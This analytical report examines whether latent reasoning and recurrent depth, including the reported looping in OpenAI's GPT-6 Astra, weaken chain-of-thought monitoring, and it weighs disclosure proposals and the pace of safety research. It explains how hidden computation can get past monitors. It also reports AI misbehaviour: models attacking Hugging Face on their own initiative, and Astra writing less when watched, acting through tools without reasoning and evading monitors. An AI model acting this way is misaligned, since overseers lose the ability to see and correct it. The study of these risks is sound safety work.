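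Training makes Coconut's hidden reasoning harder to read. An ordinary reasoning model picks each token by a random draw, and training can't trace small adjustments back through the draw. Coconut's silent steps involve no draw, so training shapes each intermediate list of numbers into whatever is most useful to the next step, whether or not people could understand it. If Coconut takes 1,000 silent steps, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of a single forward pass.

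Recurrent depth is a smaller change. In the model of Geiping and others (2025), part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes the next token. The number of repetitions can vary, so the model can do more computation for a difficult token without more parameters or more text. People can still read the tokens it writes, but more of the computation happens between them.

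Recurrent depth is harder to judge than Coconut because developers can switch between a safe-looking version and a worrying one just by changing the number of loops. As Redwood Research notes, a 60-layer model that runs twice per token has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, so choosing one over the other changes little for an overseer. If the 60-layer model ran 50 times per token, it would have the depth of 3,000 layers.

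Hidden computation would be even harder to limit if a model had opaque memory, meaning it could store its internal numbers, read them back in a later session and store new ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that no limit based on the model's layers or the length of its text would then apply. Each stored item could build on hidden computation from all the sessions before it.

### Monitoring with and without written reasoning

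Losing the text matters less if overseers can get the same information from a model's internal numbers. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used latent reasoning. These two feed their final numbers back in as input for six steps, much as Coconut does. Training also ties each of SIM-CoT's silent steps to a written one.

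The researchers tested whether a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint. They gave each model school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think." The hint was always correct. They counted a model as relying on it if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Some models ignored hints at first, so the researchers trained all of them to use hints. After that training, the version with written reasoning solved 59.5% of the maths problems when given no hint, the latent versions about 54%, and the version that answered at once 25%.

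Some monitors were language models that read text, which for the latent versions could include a rough translation of the internal numbers into tokens. Others were probes, small classifiers trained directly on the model's internal numbers. Each monitor's score is the probability that it rates a random case of hint-reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

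On maths problems like those in training, text monitors scored about 0.92 with written reasoning and 0.89 with translated latent reasoning. The next table shows how trained monitors did on unfamiliar sets of questions.

| Model's reasoning | What the monitor used | Maths | Social situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| None | Internal numbers | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written | Reasoning and answer | 0.89 | 0.64 |
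| Written | Internal numbers | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | Translation and answer | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Latent (CODI) | Internal numbers | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Translation and answer | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | Internal numbers | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written. In maths, written reasoning often showed that the model had relied on a hint, because the model would calculate one answer, such as 80, and then give another, such as 60, to match the hint. Such mismatches between reasoning and answer appeared in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. For everyday questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, since a model can find a plausible reason for almost any answer. When the researchers created mismatches by swapping in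 reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's score on everyday questions rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

These results count against the claim that latent reasoning always makes a model impossible to monitor. They are weaker evidence that giving up written reasoning would be safe. On the unfamiliar social questions, the probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.25 lower than on familiar ones, barely better than guessing. Probes also require access to a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial models.

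The test also measures less than it seems to. Once a model almost always repeats a correct hint, a monitor can do well by guessing which questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. That may be why the maths scores are high even for the model that wrote no reasoning. The maths problems took only about three written steps on average, whereas Korbak and colleagues' argument is about tasks too long for a model to do without writing out its steps. Ferreira and colleagues tested no larger model and none with recurrent depth, and they note that training had produced the behaviour they were looking for.

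Redwood Research expects methods for reading internal numbers to become less effective as models grow, and doubts that these methods will be ready to replace written reasoning soon. But it mentions work at Google DeepMind in which researchers could often tell what the hidden states of DiffusionGemma, a text-generating model, represented. We would learn more from repeating the hint test on a large model, with tasks that take hundreds of steps, than from either prediction.

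### Making the limit tighter

Developers could also deliberately reduce the amount of silent computation. Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning*, tried to do this without building a smaller model. When a token is easy to predict, a model can settle on it early and use its remaining layers to prepare for later tokens. The team wanted the model to do less of this silent computation and more of its reasoning in text.

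They added small switches at every fifth layer, which let the model stop early and pass its current numbers directly to the output. First they trained the altered model to imitate the original and to stop where the remaining layers would have changed little. Then they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, with

reward = task score − λ × (average exit layer) − β × (distance from the original model's outputs).

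A larger λ pushes the model harder to stop early, so a developer could set λ high where safety matters most and reduce it where performance matters most.

The team tested the full procedure on Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, using questions about what people in a story know and believe. Across five training runs, the average share of layers used per token fell from 98% to about 95%, and in some runs to 90%. Accuracy rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%, which was higher than the unaltered model's, but the answers were slightly less coherent. The model mostly learned to skip the last layers, and it stopped even earlier on very predictable tokens, such as the end of "walkie-talkie".

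The rise in accuracy doesn't show that less silent computation makes a model better, because the reward also trained the model on the task itself and each check used only 60 questions. Pavlova and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning became easier to monitor, which was the purpose of the change.

A 5% cut is also small compared with the doubling a developer gets by running every layer twice. Because opaque serial depth depends on the longest computation the model can do without writing anything, it doesn't fall if the model can still use every layer whenever a token seems to need it. Lowering it would require a fixed cap on the layers available for any token. The model would then lose computing steps on the hardest tokens, where it is most likely to need them, and would have to compensate by writing out more of its reasoning.

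## The dispute over recurrent depth in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which the company was about to release. The site relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim explains that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model but makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

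Safety researchers were alarmed at once. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if the report was true, it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded only with swear words. He had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which models think in internal numbers and escape human monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, critics had accused Kokotajlo and his co-authors of misleading readers with a hypothetical technology. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so its reported design is a much smaller step than the scenario's.

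Kahn (2026) collected further reactions in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, cited a July 2026 incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

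OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 before it had any reasoning models, could do little in a single step. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about Astra's architecture later. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

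Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written the paper by Korbak and colleagues a year earlier. That warning asked developers to report how well overseers can monitor their models. Both sides agreed that readable reasoning was worth protecting, but they disagreed about how much of it a company may give up and whether outsiders should have to take the company's word for the amount.

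### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra's loss of monitorability than about its cause. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the company reported a substantial decrease in monitorability in Astra's system card and wrote that Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks without a chain of thought. They add that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the looped design.

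Kahn's article comes closer to a confirmation. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI would have no need to limit a technique it wasn't using, so The Information was probably right that OpenAI uses looping.

| Claim about Astra | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Overseers can monitor its chain of thought much less well than those of earlier models | OpenAI confirmed this in the system card |
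| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki stated this, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail |
| It uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source reported this, and Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI kept the looping limited | Kahn attributes this to Pachocki and his colleagues |
| OpenAI could easily increase the looping | Greenblatt raised this as a possibility |
| Looping caused the loss of monitorability | Critics may infer this, but the claims above don't establish it |

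OpenAI could have achieved the same twofold increase in depth by adding layers at the usual pace. Redwood Research's findings on open models imply that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. Over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, that rate would multiply depth by 1.22^3.5, which is almost exactly 2.

The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how Pachocki calculated it. Google DeepMind's and Redwood Research's bounds for the smallest Gemma 3 model differ by more than the factor of two that Pachocki offered as reassurance. His comparison is informative only if he measured both models the same way.

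### Is a loop worse than more layers?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks the alarm over looping is mostly hype. His example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that sends each token through the same 22 layers twice, so it behaves like a 44-layer model but stores parameters for only 22. In a longer article on Astra, Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought, since developers have added layers to their models for years and nobody called that crossing a red line.

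A small network shows how far this defence goes. Suppose it has four layers and the two middle ones run three times. A token's numbers go through layer 1, then through layers 2 and 3 three times over, and finally through layer 4. If the middle pair runs k times, the total is

depth in layers = 1 + 2k + 1,

which gives 8 when k is 3.

| Network | Layers stored | Layers run for each token |
|---|---|---|
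| Ordinary, four layers | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary, eight layers | 8 | 8 |
| Looped, middle pair run 3 times | 4 | 8 |
| Looped, middle pair run 30 times | 4 | 62 |

An overseer has little reason to prefer the ordinary eight-layer network to the looped one with the same depth, because both produce a readable token after eight layers. The looped network may be weaker, since it repeats the same two layers in the middle, while the ordinary network can have six different layers there. Raschka is right as long as the number of repetitions stays fixed and small.

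But the developer of the looped network can go from 8 layers to 62 just by changing k, whereas the ordinary network would need 54 more layers. Greenblatt made this point in his reply to Pachocki, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* He welcomed the information about depth but said it was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could trivially turn up.

More repetitions might not improve performance, because a network trained to use three may not benefit from thirty. Greenblatt therefore asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth and get correspondingly better performance, perhaps after a tiny amount of further training. He also asked whether Astra's ability to reason silently, or to get past a monitor, was well above the earlier trend. OpenAI could answer both questions by testing the model, without publishing its design.

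Looping can also let a result bypass the written text, depending on what the model stores. In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads earlier tokens' numbers as they stood at that same layer, so a result can't get back to a lower layer unless the model writes it down. A looped layer has one set of numbers per repetition for each earlier token. If each repetition reads only the numbers from the same repetition, the old limit still holds.

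To save memory, however, a developer might keep only the numbers from the last repetition. The first repetition on a new token would then start from the model's nearly finished work on the previous token. In the four-layer example, each additional token would extend the longest hidden computation by four layers. After t tokens it would be 4t + 4 layers long, which is still 8 for one token but 404 for a hundred. The model would have to keep writing tokens to extend the computation, but they could be meaningless filler.

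Whether Pachocki's figure rules this out depends on what he counted. Opaque serial depth would include any such shortcut, but a count of the layers that Astra runs for one token would miss it.

Looping also changes a company's incentives. Kahn reports that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Replacing distinct layers with repeated ones saves memory, but running eight layers takes about the same amount of arithmetic either way. A saving in arithmetic has to come from somewhere else, and one obvious source is a shorter chain of thought. A developer who adopts looping to cut costs may therefore be rewarded for shortening the chain of thought, which is the change that worries overseers.

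Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the reasoning. OpenAI limiting its own use of the technique would not prevent that.

### Why monitoring is getting harder

On 10 November 2026, Pachocki and 14 co-authors published OpenAI's study of what affects monitorability. The co-authors included Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning, who did the work while at OpenAI. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they looked at how training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

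The team used two indirect measures. The first, no-CoT capability, is what a model can do without a chain of thought. The second, controllability, is how well it can change its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI had earlier tested controllability in 13 models.

The study links the two proxies to different stages of development. No-CoT capability improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model after pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the loss discussed earlier in connection with computing power. Controllability can rise with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models.

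The link to perplexity means that hidden reasoning improves as prediction improves. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test data, and says OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. He considers this measure the best guide to overall progress. If so, a developer could keep the same architecture and still get models that need to write out less of their reasoning with each generation.

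Earlier measurements support the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compared 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, models like GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. That length of time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Seven doublings make a factor of 128, so the 2019 figure was between one and two seconds.

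This growth began long before anyone reported looping at OpenAI. The same tests could help separate the causes. If Astra measured around four or five minutes, it would be roughly on the old trend, and looping would have added little. A result of twenty minutes would suggest that something unusual had happened, but OpenAI would still have to show whether the architecture or better pretraining was responsible.

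The increase in controllability is more abrupt. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and took comfort in how badly they controlled it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the later figures from Astra's system card, which come from more than 13,000 tasks. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the models followed instructions to change their reasoning this often:

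| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These are the most striking published numbers about Astra's chain of thought, but they are weak evidence against recurrent depth, because the November study links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and the figure had already risen almost tenfold between the two earlier models.

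Some of OpenAI's other results are more relevant to hidden reasoning. When the company told Astra that someone was monitoring its chain of thought, the model sometimes wrote much less. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it used its tools without writing any chain of thought. It became even harder to monitor when told to evade monitoring. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought has nothing to read in the attacks where Astra wrote none, but one that also watches the model's actions might still catch them.

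Pachocki and his co-authors conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. They acknowledge that both proxies are imperfect. A model that can write in lowercase on request cannot necessarily hide a plan, and Inc. Russia reports that in some trials, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

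The study partly supports what Pachocki said in September. Monitoring would probably have become harder even without a change of architecture. But his own team also lists architecture among the causes, and the causes can add up, so OpenAI can't treat looping as irrelevant. A company that expects readable reasoning to fade anyway could conclude that the remaining time is too valuable to shorten, or that a temporary safeguard isn't worth losing much performance.

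OpenAI's next release fits the prediction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found the new Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects such monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter most, but accepts that for now a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

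### What disclosure would cost

On 10 September, nine days after the first report on Astra, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out in three parts what AI companies should tell the public.

- **Architecture.** Companies would regularly report how much silent reasoning their designs allow, and outsiders would verify the reports. Redwood Research suggests opaque serial depth as the measure. Companies could also report whether a new method improves performance without a chain of thought by more than its effect on overall performance would predict.
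- **Evidence about monitoring.** Companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the full results, run experiments of their own and report what they found, perhaps every six months.
- **Policy.** Each company would say which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it weighs monitorability against performance.

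The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Including prototypes would let outsiders learn about a worrying design while there was still a realistic chance of changing it, because a company can abandon a prototype much more cheaply than a finished product.

Redwood Research admits that the main drawback is the loss of intellectual property, and it tries to limit that loss. Verifiers wouldn't need to see the architecture if they could interview employees and employees had a safe way to report false statements. A company could also give its model's depth as a multiple of the depth of an openly available model, using the same method to measure both. Such a figure would have made Pachocki's comparison checkable while revealing little about how to build Astra. The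 experiments would reveal more, since competitors could learn from a report that one unusual design reasons exceptionally well without writing out its reasoning, and would then know which kind of design to investigate.

Davies and Bearman propose a broader set of disclosures. They narrowed 21 candidate indicators to five, each corresponding to a condition that must hold for monitoring to work.

| What has to be true | What the developer would disclose |
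|---|---|
| The model needs its chain of thought for complex reasoning | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | A legibility score |
| It reflects the model's actual computation | Scores on tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading it helps | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone |

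Only the first row concerns architecture. A model could pass that test and still fail any of the others, for instance by writing readable but unfaithful text. A depth limit alone would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They found that no company had reported all five indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company, which they take as a sign that full reporting is feasible. However, the companies had mostly used private tests and different methods, so outsiders could not repeat the results or compare the companies. Sharing raw chains of thought is also risky, because rivals could train models on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information.

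Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure would embarrass companies that let monitorability decline, and would assure each company that its rivals were also making sacrifices to preserve it. Astra casts doubt on the first hope, because OpenAI disclosed the decline, drew much criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman themselves conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. Disclosure would still have helped in the dispute of early September, when researchers had to judge a major design decision from an anonymous source and a post on X.

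### Bans and technical alternatives

Some safety researchers want a firmer rule. Hashim describes a view that no company should trade any monitorability for performance, however little, because the first step breaks the norm. Adler's talk of a red line implies something similar. A strict rule has a practical advantage, because once companies accept one doubling of depth, there is no obvious reason to stop at the next.

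A ban on latent reasoning would need to define it, and looping is a poor definition. A ban on looping would forbid Nanbeige, which has 44 effective layers, but permit an ordinary model with 200. A ban on systems that carry out long reasoning entirely in their internal numbers would fit the purpose better, but it probably wouldn't cover recurrent depth with a few repetitions. A cap on opaque serial depth would treat loops and extra layers alike and would also cover the shortcut through stored numbers. Regulators would first need to agree on how to calculate that depth and decide how much is too much, which no published experiment has established.

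Any such rule would require companies to accept lower performance or use more computing power. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, and the extra expense and delay add up across millions of requests. The cap also wouldn't address the decline caused by better pretraining, which is the target of Pachocki's own proposal. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they have something like a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

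Developers could instead permit hidden reasoning and try to read it directly. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating monitors that use a model's internal numbers. If these worked well enough, a ban would give up useful capability for little gain in safety. But in the hint experiments with small latent-reasoning models, one of the probes did barely better than guessing on unfamiliar questions. A developer that loosens the limit before the monitors are ready will have no safeguard if they work poorly.

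Training may be able to restore some of the lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage after ordinary training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information. If C is the chain of thought, Y is the output and H stands for uncertainty, then

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

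The value is high when reading the chain of thought removes much of a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do. The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model has no direct incentive to learn how to fool one.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses. The method could preserve some of the benefit of readable reasoning while giving up less than a ban would, but it doesn't restore a model's need to write out its reasoning, and a chain of thought that predicts the output well can still leave out the reason for it.

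## How the pace of capabilities changes the amount of safety research

A company that limits looping to keep its models' reasoning readable may have weaker models for a time, and its safety researchers would have to work with them. But the slowdown also postpones the dangerous systems the research is meant to prepare for, so researchers may work more slowly and still get more done before those systems arrive.

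### Two ways to count safety work

Suppose we could measure the general ability of the best available models on a single scale, and call their level c. Let v be the number of levels capabilities rise in a year, and let s(c) be the safety progress researchers make in a year with models of level c. If capable models help safety research, s(c) rises with c.

Capabilities take 1/v years to rise by one level, and researchers make progress at the rate s(c) during that time. A small step dc in capability therefore adds s(c)/v × dc units of safety work. Adding up the steps gives

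safety work by level C = ∫₀^C s(c)/v dc.

As an example, let s(c) = c, so that safety research makes no progress without capable models and goes four times as fast at level 4 as at level 1. If capabilities rise by one level a year, they reach level 4 in year 4. Over those four years, safety research speeds up from 0 to 4 units a year and produces 8 units in total. If capabilities rise half as fast, they reach only level 2 by year 4, and researchers have produced 4 units. Researchers then average 3 units a year over the four more years it takes to reach level 4, which brings the total to 16.

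| Speed of capabilities | Safety work by year 4 | Level in year 4 | Safety work by level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 8 units | 4 | 8 units |
| Half a level a year | 4 units | 2 | 16 units |

A slowdown can mean less safety work by a given date but more by a given level of capability. Halving the pace v doubles the safety work done per unit of capability, s(c)/v, at every level, however much researchers need capable models. Only the loss by date depends on that need. If models gave researchers no help, the rate of safety work s would be constant, and researchers would have done the same amount by year 4 at either speed.

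### When each count is the right one

Counting safety research by capability level makes sense when the danger comes from new AI systems and appears only once they are capable enough. If a system could escape human control at level 4 but not at level 2, it matters little that researchers have done only 4 units of work by year 4, because the best models are still at level 2.

Counting safety research by date makes sense when the slowdown doesn't delay the danger, which can happen when a competitor keeps going. If only one company limits looping and a rival still reaches level 4 in year 4, the cautious company's researchers will have done 4 units of work by then instead of 8, unless they can use the rival's models. A limit that nobody knows how to remove, or a rule that binds every company, delays level 4 for everyone. An architectural limit can therefore help safety research when the whole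 field has it and hurt when only one company keeps it.

### Faster replacement leaves each model less time

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the matching argument about speeding up. It argues against powerful countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Supporters of a race can argue that slowing down gains little because alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, depends on progress in the most advanced systems.

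Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by supposing that racing doubles the speed of AI development at every point. New systems then replace old ones twice as quickly, so safety researchers can use each generation for only half as long. They make less progress with each generation, and therefore less in total by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. This is the integral above with v doubled.

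Racing also encourages companies to move people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities, which lowers s and raises v. An architectural limit doesn't necessarily do the opposite, since a company that runs into one may put even more people on capabilities to get past it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that technical research is only part of the preparation. Governments have to pass laws, rival countries have to reach agreements and institutions have to adapt, and better AI speeds up this work only a little. In the pace model, s is almost flat for such work, so a slowdown only slightly reduces how much of it is done by any given date and leaves much more time for it before dangerous systems arrive.

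### The level at which progress stalls

The example spreads the slowdown evenly, but an architectural limit may let capabilities rise quickly to some level and then hold them there. With s(c) = c, a one-year stall adds 1 unit of safety work at level 1 and almost 4 units just below level 4. Suppose capabilities take six years to reach level 4 instead of four. Researchers produce 12 units in total if capabilities rise steadily, 10 if the two extra years are a stall at level 1, and almost 16 if the stall comes just below level 4.

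AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a common objection to slowing AI early, which is that safety work probably goes best just before someone builds the risky system. On this view, the best strategy may be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. The objection has some force, because alignment research before 2020 was largely theoretical and researchers had nothing like today's language models to experiment on.

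*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which safety research proceeds at a moderate rate until AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to roughly its pre-AGI rate and becomes very slow after several more years. Under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy in the model is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists, before deploying it widely. In some cases, the best policy also includes speeding up AGI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

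That last recommendation depends on waiting being harmful. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die each day, and assumes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In the pace model, hurrying through the early levels never adds safety work by itself. The time saved helps safety only if developers spend it at a later, more productive level.

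Stopping late can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also measures danger by capability level instead of by month. Some of the danger comes from each step to a stronger model, and slowing down doesn't change it. The rest comes from running a model and builds up for as long as the model is in use. Safety knowledge reduces both.

Gan's numerical example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A 12-month pause at the start adds only about 1.8% of risk during the pause, and the research done in that year cuts the total risk to 40%. By the end of the period, the model in use is so dangerous that pausing then would still carry a roughly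 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce the fall from 75% to 40%, so the fall is not a finding, and surveys of AI researchers give far lower risks than 75%. But the example shows that Bostrom's late pause depends on developers being able to study the finished system without giving it much chance to do harm.

People planning a deliberate pause can at least try to stop at the right level of capability, whereas an architectural limit could stop progress at any level, which may be too low for safety research to be useful or too high for it to be safe.

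### When the gain disappears

The pace model assumes that a slowdown leaves s(c) unchanged. This assumption fails if the architectural limit blocks the abilities safety researchers need more than it blocks the abilities that make AI dangerous. If c now measures only dangerous ability, and the limit leaves a share k of a model's usefulness to safety researchers at each level, then safety work by level 4 is 8k/v.

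| Speed of dangerous ability | Usefulness that remains | Safety work by level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One level a year | 100% | 8 units |
| Half a level a year | 100% | 16 units |
| Half a level a year | 50% | 8 units |
| Half a level a year | 25% | 4 units |
| 0.8 levels a year | 70% | 7 units |

A slowdown increases the total amount of safety research only if the share of usefulness that models lose as research assistants is smaller than the share by which progress slows. If progress slows by half, models would have to lose more than half their usefulness before the total decreased. If progress slows by 20%, a loss of just over 20% is enough. The worst limits for safety are therefore those that barely slow dangerous abilities but make models much worse research assistants. A lack of continual learning could be such a limit if it kept models from following a research project for months but still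 let them carry out a short cyberattack.

An architectural limit that makes a model bad at safety research will often make it bad at capabilities research too, so it may slow dangerous progress more than it first appears to. How much this helps depends on which ability is limited. Capabilities researchers can usually check an idea against a benchmark, while alignment researchers more often have to judge what indirect evidence means, so a limit on judgement could slow safety research more than capabilities research.

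The limit on hidden computation may change k in the opposite direction. Researchers can learn more from a model, and check its work more easily, when they can read its reasoning. Suppose keeping this limit slows capabilities by 10% but makes models 20% more useful to safety researchers at each level. Safety work done by level 4 then rises from 8 units to 10.7, and work done by year 4 rises slightly, to 8.6. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the example shows that keeping a limit doesn't have to reduce the amount of safety research, even by a given date.

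Lower funding can also cancel the gain from slower progress. If safety budgets depend on how capable models are, the pace model already includes them in s(c). But if they depend on how fast capabilities are rising, because rapid progress attracts investors and frightens governments, halving v could also halve s, and researchers would do no more work by level 4 than before. However, safety spending doesn't reliably follow capabilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke its promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligent AI. The company disbanded the team in 2024.

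Researchers may also run out of useful work during a long stall. Suppose a stall at level 4 adds 4 units of safety work in its first year, and each later year adds half as much as the year before. A three-year stall then adds 7 units, and a stall of any length adds no more than 8. Under these assumptions, an architectural limit that lasts decades helps technical safety research only slightly more than one that lasts three years.

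Finally, some dangers exist whether or not AI advances. A pandemic or a nuclear war could happen during the extra years a slowdown adds, and safe, more capable AI might have helped prevent it. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, estimates that delay is worth this added risk if each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

A rival that will catch up by a certain date creates a harder deadline. In Gan's example, the leading company can delay by up to a year before its rival catches up, which gives it 30 months in all. To keep the risk under a chosen monthly ceiling, researchers have to make the final model about 57 times safer, which means halving its danger nearly six times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research is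 less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan describes one plan that meets both at 69% of the assumed productivity, in which the company does only safety research for a year before resuming development.

More computing power can't easily replace the missing time in this example. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns.

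### What AI systems now add to safety research

Until recently, the idea that capable models would help researchers was largely a forecast. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

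For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the outcome with the other agents. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or using the test data. The team scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed,

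gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so raising a score from 0.40 to 0.85 closes 75% of the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks in a way that gave zero if any of them failed to improve, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

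The team also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, up to eight hours each to propose ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the six researchers who worked on it.

This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers each submitted a method once and couldn't improve it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them. Such a search is attractive because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, while a researcher cost $150.

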